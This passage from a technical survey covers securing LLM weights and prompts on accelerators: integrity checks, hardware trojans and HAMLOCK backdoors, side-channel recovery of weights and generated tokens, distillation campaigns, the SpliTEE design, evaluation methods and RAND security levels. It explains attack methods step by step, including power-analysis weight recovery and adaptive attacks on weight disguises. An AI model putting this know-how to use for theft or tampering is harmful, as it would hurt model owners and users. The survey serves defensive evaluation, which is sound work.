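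| Hash, when the model loads | files altered on the customer's own disk | changes in memory afterwards |
| AttestLLM, every 100 tokens | a replaced or fine-tuned model | changes that keep the watermark intact or fall in unsampled layers |
| Message authentication code, at every read | any change to the stored weights, including flipped bits | errors in the calculation |

A load-time check would not have stopped Eclypsium's attack if the weights were changed after loading. A message authentication code could stop it, but only if the attacker could not also change the program that checks the code. This is a reason to put the check in the chip.

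All four checks depend on a chip without malicious circuitry. A trojan key leaves the weights unchanged, so the hashes and codes would still be correct. HAMLOCK's altered weights would fail a comparison with a clean original, but a dishonest manufacturer could build a chip that skips the comparison or always reports success. Hardware attestation would not help either, because a chip with a hidden trojan can still carry a genuine certificate from its maker.

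A customer could instead run some of the same inputs on chips from different manufacturers and compare the answers. This needs no access to the chips' designs, and it would expose a trojan key as soon as the inputs included the affected class. It would expose a HAMLOCK backdoor only if an input contained the trigger. A customer who compared every answer would catch the backdoor the first time an attacker used it, but would have to run every calculation twice.

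## What still leaks during use

Even when memory is encrypted, an accelerator's power use, radio emissions and timing can vary with the numbers it handles. Someone who measures these signals may learn about the model or the prompt. The model's answers also contain information about the model.

### Recovering the architecture

Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, placed an electromagnetic probe under a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer, while its CPU ran Llama 3.2 1B. The recording of a single token showed the embedding lookup (which turns the token into numbers), the 16 transformer blocks and the final projection in sequence. A recording of a whole answer also showed its length, because each token after the first produced its own burst of activity.

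This reveals nothing new about a Llama model, whose architecture is public. With a private model, it could reveal the architecture to a thief who has stolen only the weights.

### Recovering weights from a GPU

The usual way to extract weights relies on the fact that a chip uses more power when more bits in a register change. The attacker feeds in known inputs, records the chip's emissions, and predicts how many bits would change for each possible weight. The correct weight is the one whose predictions best match the recordings.

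Suppose a register starts at 0000 and receives the product of a secret weight and a known input. With inputs of 1, 2 and 3, a weight of 3 would give 0011, 0110 and 1001, each of which changes two bits. A weight of 5 would give 0101, 1010 and 1111, which change two, two and four bits. If the emissions are strongest for the third input, 5 is the better guess.

*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) used this method on Tensor Cores, the units that do most of the matrix arithmetic in recent NVIDIA GPUs. The researchers recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small image network on a Jetson Orin Nano. They placed the probe directly over the exposed chip and chose inputs that made each result depend on only one weight. The attack needed roughly 100,000 to 300,000 recordings on average, while an earlier attack on a GPU's general-purpose units needed millions. For one weight,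 combining data from three moments in the calculation cut the number to about 10,000.

Language models have billions of weights, but an attacker may not need them all. Many developers adapt a public model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-8 addition has 65,536 numbers, while the full matrix has 16.8 million.

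Even so, Horvath and colleagues calculate that each 16-bit weight in Llama 3.2 1B could take up to 2⁴⁴ (about 18 trillion) guesses. The attacker would also have to vary one input to a calculation while holding the others constant, but a language model's embeddings are fixed, so the attacker cannot choose the inputs freely. The researchers suggest forcing the values with a laser might work, but concede this may not be very practical.

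The researchers also used an antenna to pick up emissions from an RTX 4090 running Llama 3.2 1B, and detected leakage up to one metre away through glass. In one test, 300,000 recordings showed a statistical difference between runs with a fixed weight and runs with a random one. Detecting that a signal depends on a weight is much easier than working out the weight, and they call this part of their work exploratory.

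### Recovering answers and prompts

Researchers have had more success recovering words than weights. Alhalawani and colleagues recorded the Raspberry Pi's emissions during the final projection, turned the recordings into images of frequency over time, and trained an image classifier on them. The classifier was 97.2% accurate at identifying which of 50 health and privacy words the model was generating.

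A second version estimated the hidden state h, the 2,048 numbers from which the model chooses its next token. The attacker then multiplied it by the model's public output matrix W to get a score for each of 128,256 tokens:

z = Wh

The attack identified the right token 94.3% of the time for words in the training recordings. For words not in those recordings, the right token was among the top 100 candidates in 67% of cases but practically never in the top five. The attack could therefore suggest the subject of an unfamiliar answer but not recover its text.

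The researchers also trained a model to reconstruct the prompt from the hidden state, and it recovered the key word in 88.7% of cases. However, each prompt was a request to repeat that word, so recovering it was not much harder than recovering the answer.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers fixed the processor's clock speed, used an electrical signal to line up the recordings, and collected about 2,400 recordings per word, although 250 per word were enough for 89% accuracy in the 50-word test. Keeping the weights secret would block the second version, which needs W and hidden states from the attacker's own copy, but not the 50-word classifier, because an attacker with a similar device could collect labelled recordings without seeing the weights.

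Some attacks need no probe. The embedding lookup reads one row of a table for each token, and a program that shares the processor's cache can time its own memory accesses to work out which row the model has just read. Alhalawani and colleagues cite an attack of this kind that recovered up to 40% of English text. They also cite Whisper Leak, which infers the topic of a conversation from the size and timing of encrypted network packets, so protecting the server's memory does not prevent it.

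### Skipping zeros

Some accelerators save time by skipping multiplications by zero, so their speed depends on how many zeros the data contains. Networks that use ReLU produce many zeros.

Suppose a neuron calculates 2x − 3 and then applies ReLU. Its output is zero until x passes 1.5. An attacker who slowly raises x and sees the running time change at 1.5 learns that the constant is −1.5 times the weight, though not the value of either. The 2024 attack on HPNN exploited the same kink in the output, but here the attacker finds it from timing alone. Llama models use SiLU, which almost never gives exactly zero, so they should leak less in this way unless the chip rounds small values to zero.

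### Countermeasures and what they cost

The simplest way to stop zero-skipping from leaking information is to switch it off. If half the values are zero, a chip that had skipped them all must then do twice as many multiplications. Switching it off adds little work for a model with few zeros.

The software can hide which token it is processing by reading every row of the embedding table and keeping only the one it needs. For Llama 3.2 1B, the table holds about 263 million numbers, roughly a fifth of the model, so the software would read about a fifth more data to generate each token. This constant access pattern still doesn't hide the model's architecture. Alhalawani and colleagues cite a study of chips that compute inside their memory, in which fixed access patterns revealed the layer types.

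Masking splits a secret value into random parts. To hide h, the chip picks a random r and calculates

W(h − r) + Wr = Wh

Neither product on its own reveals h, but the chip does twice as many multiplications. Splitting the weights as well requires four products instead of one, and non-linear functions need more complicated methods. Horvath and colleagues point out that attackers have long defeated masking in encryption chips by combining measurements from several moments in each recording. Masking therefore increases the number of recordings an attack needs, but does not make the attack impossible.

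These overheads are counts of operations and data, not measured slowdowns. Alhalawani and colleagues recommend masking, metal shielding and shuffling the order of calculations, but they tested none of them. Shielding is a weak defence against a device's owner, who can remove it.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation requires none of this measurement, because a competitor needs only the model's answers. No chip feature described so far prevents it.

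In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying its Claude models in this way. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An Anthropic report published on 10 September accused at least seven Chinese laboratories. The table gives figures for four of them, taken from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

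| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | June to July |

According to the report, Alibaba's operators made Claude write out its reasoning before answering by adding a fixed instruction to every request. They then used the reasoning to train Alibaba's Qwen models.

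The figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. The US government supports the general claim. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI name six companies and describe distillation as the core of their development strategy. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), in China's state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute. He called an earlier accusation against Alibaba an attempt to hold back Chinese technology, and noted that distillation is common across the industry. SenseTime is one of the seven companies in the September report.

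It is also unclear how much the copying helped. Anthropic could not measure the gains precisely, but Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, called them "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*.

### What rate limits and withheld scores change

A rate limit caps how many requests each account can make. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent almost 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. With a limit of 100 a day, it would have needed about 30,000 accounts, which would have cost more. But The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) describes a single proxy network that ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned.

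A limit would hardly have affected other campaigns. Infobae reports that Moonshot secretly forwarded about 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 accounts. That is fewer than six requests per account per day, and they came from real users, so they would have looked ordinary.

Anthropic also looks for suspicious patterns across accounts and checks the identity of high-risk customers more strictly, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*. Such defences can at least divert an attacker. Zhipu reportedly stopped trying to copy the cyber abilities of Anthropic's most advanced model, Fable, and turned to the older Opus 4.6. But Moonshot got around protections meant to hide Claude's reasoning.

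A developer can also withhold the logits, the scores z that the model gives every possible next token, because they reveal far more than the text does. Llama 3.2 1B computes all 128,256 scores from the 2,048 numbers in h, so an attacker who collects the full scores for a few thousand prompts can find the model's width by counting their independent directions. The attacker can also use these scores to recover the output matrix W, apart from an unknown mixing of its 2,048 columns.

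Withholding the scores stops this calculation and makes distillation less efficient, because the attacker sees only the chosen token instead of a score for every possible token. It would also hamper attempts to replace LLA's locked block by distillation, as well as the published attacks on LLA's key, which compared these scores with the locked model's. A competitor can still train on the text of the answers.

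Neither measure is easy to enforce on a customer's own device. The developer can't block the customer there by closing an account, so the protected software would have to count requests itself and keep the scores inside the TEE.

### Hiding prompts as well as weights

A confidential GPU can hide both weights and prompts from the company that runs the server. The model's owner still needs to know that the software in the TEE cannot export the weights, and the user needs to know that it does not record prompts. Attestation can assure both, but only if each has reviewed the software or trusts someone who has.

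Without a confidential GPU, what leaks depends even more on the design. Weight obfuscation disguises the weights but usually sends the GPU readable inputs, which can reveal the prompt. A design for private prompts can disguise the inputs but leave the weights readable.

### How SpliTEE works

*SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) presents a design of the second type. The company running the model owns it and already has the weights, and the user wants to keep the prompt from the company. The researchers assume that the GPU's operator reads everything the GPU receives but performs the calculations correctly. They trust the TEE, an Intel TDX virtual machine, and exclude side channels and distillation.

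For an input x and a weight matrix W, the system works as follows:

1. Before any prompt arrives, the TEE generates random noise η, calculates Wη and stores both.
2. The TEE sends x + η to the GPU.
3. The GPU returns W(x + η).
4. The TEE subtracts Wη, which leaves Wx, and never uses that noise again.

Fresh noise avoids the weakness that Saini and colleagues exploited, but the TEE has to calculate and store a new Wη for every use. By a rough count, Llama 3.2 3B needs about 4 MB of stored noise and corrections per token, or 4 GB for a conversation of 1,000 tokens.

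With Llama 3.2 3B, SpliTEE took 8.4 times as long as an unprotected GPU on average, while running everything in the TEE took 14 times as long. Confidential GPUs lose far less speed, so SpliTEE makes the most sense on servers that don't have them.

### Privacy against accuracy

Slalom, an earlier system, hides inputs completely by converting them to whole numbers and adding random numbers modulo a prime. The conversion rounds both inputs and weights, which changes the model's answers. SpliTEE keeps ordinary decimal arithmetic, but adding large noise also causes rounding errors. On a seven-digit calculator, for example, adding 1,000,000 to 1.234567 gives 1,000,001, and subtracting 1,000,000 leaves 1.

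SpliTEE sets the amount of noise with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an observer can learn from noisy data. The standard deviation of the noise is Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that replacing one token could change the input. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. The table compares the protected model's 200-token answers to 100 prompts with the unprotected model's answers.

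| Setting | Identical answers | Matching tokens | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε ≈ 0.08 (average) | 10% | 42.55% | 95.56% |
| ε = 0.5 | 67% | 85.43% | 99.36% |
| ε = 1 | 84% | 91.49% | 99.67% |
| ε = 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Slalom | 0% | 20.22% | 93.11% |

These figures measure agreement with the original model, not whether the answers were correct. One changed token can alter everything after it without making the answer worse.

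To test privacy, the researchers trained a language model to reconstruct prompts from what the GPU receives in the first layer. Without noise, the reconstructions were about 80% similar in meaning to the real prompts. With ε = 1, similarity fell to about 5%, and the reconstructions shared fewer words with the real prompts than unrelated prompts share with one another. The attack still failed at ε = 1,000 but succeeded at 2,500.

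The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results suggest. With ε = 1, an observer who sees one disguised input and must choose between two possible tokens can be right at most 69% of the time. But the GPU receives at least three disguised inputs per token in each of the model's 28 layers, or at least 84 in total. The values of ε combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the combined ε for one token is at least √84, or about 9.2. At that level, the guarantee no longer rules out an observer guessing correctly almost every time.

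Batan Arachchige and colleagues acknowledge that a full guarantee would have to count every disguised input, which they say would require an overwhelming amount of noise. The case for ε = 1 therefore rests on the failure of their own attacks. Each attack used inputs from only one layer, so an attacker who combined inputs from all 28 layers might do better.

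## How protections are measured and compared

Researchers cannot measure security directly, so they attack a protected model and report how much of the secret they recovered or how well their copy works. They may also report how much the protection slows the model down. A design can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### What a sound test needs

The tester has to specify what the attacker can see and change, how often they can query the protected model, how much data and computing power they have, and what counts as success. The tester should also assume that the attacker knows how the protection works and lacks only the keys. Cryptographers have followed this rule since the nineteenth century, because designs rarely stay secret for long.

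The result of an attack on a protected model means little without two reference points. The upper one is the performance of a copy made from the unprotected weights, and the lower one is the black-box baseline, the performance of a copy made using only the model's responses to queries. The attackers who make these two copies should have the same data and computing power as the attacker being tested.

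The tester should also measure security and speed with the same settings. LLA, for example, achieved its strongest protection and its smallest overhead at different key lengths.

### Damage under a wrong key

Testers usually measure a lock by the model's average accuracy with random wrong keys, which is the accuracy a thief can expect from one guess. Suppose 99 out of 100 wrong keys reduce a model to 25% on a four-option exam, and one leaves it at 60%. The average is 25.35%, about the same as answering at random, but a thief who tries all 100 keys has a model that scores 60%. Testers should therefore report the accuracy with the best wrong key as well as the average.

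A large drop in accuracy under wrong keys also doesn't mean that the right key is hard to find. Random 128-bit HPNN keys cut LeNet's accuracy to 16.4%, yet the 2024 attack found the right key in ten seconds.

### Share of the key or positions recovered

A random guess gets half the bits of a key right on average, so an attack that recovers 50% of them does no better than chance. When the secret is a position within each group of 16, a random guess gets about 6% of the positions right.

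Even when an attacker has a high share of a key's bits right, that figure can make the key look safer than it is. If 124 bits of a 128-bit key are right but the attacker doesn't know which four are wrong, there are about 10.7 million possible corrections, and trying them all at 1,000 tests a second takes three hours. A low share can also mislead, because LLA's rotation may let an attacker restore the outliers while most positions are still wrong.

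Recovery measures are most useful for explaining why an attack worked. Zhou and colleagues checked each stage of Collapse, their attack on disguised weights, in three runs on BERT-Base. The attack restored all the columns to their original order. It found 99.22% of the weights altered by the sparse mask, and 99.36% of the weights it identified as altered had been. These results show that the attack undid the disguise and did not rely only on the training that followed.

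### Accuracy and agreement of the copy

A thief cares mainly about how well the copy works. Surrogate accuracy measures this by scoring the copy on the original model's task. The result applies only to that task, so a copy that classifies film reviews correctly may still answer questions poorly.

Agreement is how often the copy and the original give the same answer, right or wrong. If two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on only 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). High agreement matters most to someone who wants to use the copy to prepare attacks on the original, because those attacks rely on weaknesses that both models share.

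For generated text, giving both models the same text and comparing their next-token probabilities works better. "Fidelity" also has different meanings in different papers. In the LLA paper it is the share of positions recovered, but researchers who study model extraction often use it to mean agreement between the two models' outputs.

### The extraction game

Zhou and colleagues define success with a game between the attacker and the model's owner. The attacker knows the architecture, the public model from which the owner made the private one, and the method of disguise. The game then has three limits:

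- T is the number of differently disguised copies the attacker can observe. For each copy, they see every layer's input, its disguised weights and the GPU's result.
- B is the number of labelled examples they can use.
- δ is the loss of accuracy they will tolerate.

The attacker can use any method whose running time does not grow exponentially, and can choose later queries after seeing earlier results. They win if their copy M̂ satisfies

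Acc(M̂) ≥ Acc(M) − δ

where M is the original model and both accuracies come from the same test data. Zhou and colleagues set δ to 5 percentage points and limited B to 1% of the original training data.

The limits affect who wins, because a design that changes its secrets often might survive with T = 1 and fail with T = 4, the minimum that Collapse needs. The rules also exclude side channels and require the attacker to follow the protocol, so they would not allow Saini and colleagues' attack, which fed specially chosen numbers into the TEE.

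### The black-box baseline

With enough labelled examples, an attacker might train an accurate copy of the model without using the disguised weights. The black-box baseline shows how much of the copy's accuracy comes from the examples alone.

The black-box baseline can also reveal a leak when an attack fails. Zhou and colleagues tested their proposed stronger disguise on a small Qwen model that classifies sentiment. The attacker's copy scored 66.94%, far below the 94.14% possible with the unprotected weights. But a copy made with only black-box access scored 51.17%, so the disguised weights still added almost 16 points.

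A poorly trained baseline exaggerates such gains. In this test, the black-box attacker had about 670 labelled examples and did barely better than random guessing between two answers. More careful training might have produced a better copy, and the disguised weights would then have added less.

### An invented example

Suppose a company's model is 92% accurate. An attacker who can only query it trains a copy that reaches 70%. If the attacker also has the disguised weights, the copy reaches 88%. In this invented example, the disguise fails even though it doesn't reveal any weight exactly.

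With δ at 5 points, the attacker needs 87% and therefore wins. The disguised weights closed most of the gap between the black-box copy and the original:

(88 − 70) / (92 − 70) ≈ 82%

If every recovered weight were slightly wrong, the company could truthfully say that the thief recovered no weight exactly, even though the stolen copy would be nearly as good as the original.

If the attacker had reached only 71% with the disguised weights, the one-point gain over the 70% baseline could easily be chance, and the tester would need to repeat the experiment. If the attacker had reached 60%, they would discard that copy and use the 70% one. A score below the baseline usually means that the attack was poor. Zhou and colleagues got such a score when they trained the disguised weights directly, so that test gave little evidence about the disguises.

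Zhou and colleagues divide the copy's accuracy by the baseline instead of using the share of the gap. In the invented example, this gives 1.26, and a perfect copy would score 1.31. In their Qwen test, an attacker with the unprotected weights would score 1.84 because the baseline was low. The share of the gap is easier to compare between tests.

### What a protection costs

Designers can count arithmetic operations before they build anything, but the count leaves out the time needed to move data. Zhou and colleagues timed the TEE's corrections for one layer of BERT-Base. Undoing a permutation took 4.12 milliseconds even though it needs no arithmetic, while undoing scaling, which needs a division for every number, took 0.87 milliseconds.

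Latency is the delay before a user gets a result. Chrapek and colleagues compared latency with a limit of 200 milliseconds per word, roughly the time a person takes to read one. A 20% slowdown matters little to a reader if the model stays well below that limit. Their latency plots left out about 0.64% of the samples as extreme values, so the plots do not show the rare long delays that a user might notice.

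The measured loss also depends on the baseline. With Intel's TDX, the loss was up to 10.68% compared with running directly on the machine, but only 3.02 to 7.01% compared with an ordinary virtual machine, which many cloud customers would use anyway. When the model ran on two processors instead of one, the loss rose to between 12.11 and 23.81%.

Extra memory traffic matters most when a model serves one user, and may hardly affect one that processes a large batch.

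Papers usually report chip area as a percentage of a particular accelerator's area, so the same circuit has a much higher percentage on a small chip than on a data-centre GPU. Energy depends on power and time, so a chip that draws 5% more power and takes 10% longer uses 15.5% more energy.

### Why designers' own attacks are weak evidence

Attacking a design can prove that it has a weakness but not that it is secure, because an attack may fail only because the attacker gave up too soon. Designers who test their own work have less reason than outsiders to keep looking for flaws, and their tests may miss the same flaws they overlooked in the design.

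An adaptive attack targets the particular defence under test. Zhou and colleagues describe an adapted version of the Collapse attack for a disguise that also changes its sparse mask every time. The original attack counts independent directions among columns, and a changing mask would disturb the count. The adapted version repeats the count on small samples of rows, many of which contain no altered weights.

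If the mask alters 0.002% of the weights, as in NNSplitter, a sample of 64 rows and 64 columns has about a 92% chance of containing no altered weights. The lowest count that recurs is therefore probably correct. Samples with higher counts help the attacker find the altered weights. Zhou and colleagues describe this version but report no results for it.

Their own stronger disguise has faced only the unmodified Collapse, but they have published their code, so other researchers can try an adaptive attack.

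### How a proof by reduction works

A proof by reduction shows that anyone who could break a protection could also solve some other problem. If that problem is hard, so is breaking the protection, even with methods nobody has thought of yet.

Zhou and colleagues use this reasoning to compare a combination of disguises with its parts. Suppose a TEE applies disguise P and then disguise Q:

1. Assume that someone has an attack that defeats the combination.
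2. An attacker who faces only P applies Q to the exposed weights, using secrets of their own.
3. The result looks exactly like the output of the combination, so the attack works on it.

Anyone who can break the combination can therefore break P alone, so the combination is at least as hard to break as P. The proof depends on step 3, because the attacker must be able to imitate everything they would have seen from the combination.

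This does not make the combination secure, because P may be easy to break. Collapse defeated the four common disguises both individually and together. A useful proof must rest on a problem that experts have good reason to think is hard. ArrowCloak named such a problem but did not supply the reduction.

Even a correct proof covers only the attacks in its threat model, which may leave out power measurements or programming errors. Homomorphic encryption has formal guarantees that TEEs lack, as Chrapek and colleagues note, but those guarantees do not cover tampering.

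Failed attacks can be good evidence that a protection is secure if there are enough of them. No proof shows that breaking AES is as hard as solving a well-known hard problem, but cryptographers have tried to break it for more than 25 years. None of the weight disguises or model locks has had comparable scrutiny.

### RAND's five security levels

Protections for model weights need to match the capabilities of the likely attacker. RAND (2024) defined five security levels, from SL1 to SL5. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it and adds others meant to stop a more capable attacker.

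| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of hardware measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | devices with a hardware root of trust |
| SL2 | professional hackers making a moderate effort | hardware security keys for logging in |
| SL3 | criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | separate devices for handling weights |
| SL4 | most standard operations by leading state hackers | confidential computing, hardware limits on output |
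| SL5 | most top-priority operations by the most capable states | side-channel defences, formal verification of key circuits |

RAND recommends some hardware measures at all five levels, but at SL4 it stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware with the most critical functions. A hardware limit on output slows theft even if an attacker gets past every other defense. At one megabit per second, a terabyte of weights would take about 93 days to copy, while the same connection could carry roughly 30,000 tokens of text a second. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

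RAND based the levels on published evidence and interviews with about 30 experts. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a strategic next step.

The experts also estimated different attackers' chances of succeeding in a single operation. According to RAND (2024), an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, compared with more than 80% for the most capable state. If ten attackers each had an independent 20% chance, there would be about an 89% chance that at least one would succeed.

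No single mechanism in the final table is enough to reach a RAND security level. RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, along with measures against bribery, break-ins and stolen passwords. The levels cover only theft of the weights, so a system could meet one and still be open to corruption.

### Changes to the levels in 2026

In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that companies can now build SL5 facilities with proven technology. These facilities would only run finished models, with fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so the claim still needs a working example.

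RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls against 31 kinds of attack. RAND says organisations can introduce them within six to 12 months.

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose a draft standard on behalf of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Unlike RAND's original security levels, the draft also covers corruption and attacks that stop a model from working.

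Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to control access to their own memory, encrypt their connections, run only approved code and resist physical tampering. They point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs rely on a CPU's TEE for memory isolation and code checks, and that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

Current accelerators also lack protection against composition attacks, in which someone combines several approved operations to copy data out. For example, one approved program might move weights into a buffer, and another might send out the buffer's contents. Thiergart and colleagues suggest having the chip verify the sequence of operations, or allowing only larger programs that reviewers have checked for such leaks. They warn that new security features take chipmakers years to develop, so AI companies that want SL5 by 2028 or 2029 need to ask for them now.

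The Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3. The report relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. If the report is correct, both companies are below the level at which RAND calls for confidential computing.

### The main mechanisms compared

In the table below, "new chip" means one that manufacturers do not yet sell. The last column gives the strongest published attack. If nobody has published a test of an attack, it gives an apparent weakness instead.

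| Mechanism | What the owner must trust | Harms addressed | New chip? | Evidence | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPNN | the chip's key store | theft | yes | designers' tests | recovered every key bit on four networks |
| LLA | the key store and a check on which models run | theft | yes | designers' tests, no chip built | recovered up to 86% of positions in the smallest lock |
| TZ-LLM | the processor, NPU and secure software | theft, altered files | no, but needs the manufacturer's help | prototype | untested: reading memory after a cold boot |
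| Confidential GPU | the chipmakers and the virtual machine's software | theft, corruption and leakage by the host | no | commercial use, independent speed tests | TEE.fail, using forged attestation |
| Weight obfuscation | the CPU's TEE | theft | no | tests against earlier attacks | Collapse, with nearly the original accuracy |
| Memory encryption with MACs | the accelerator and its key | theft from memory, corruption | yes | standard ciphers, simulated speed | untested: SeDA's related pads |
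| Key release after attestation | the chipmakers' keys, the broker and the approved software | theft | no | OPAQUE's own tests | TEE.fail, using a stolen attestation key |
| Signed model files | the publisher and its private key | corruption before loading | no | standard cryptography | changing the weights after loading |
| AttestLLM | the TEE and the operating system | replacement or fine-tuning of the model | no | designers' tests | untested: changes too small to affect the watermark |
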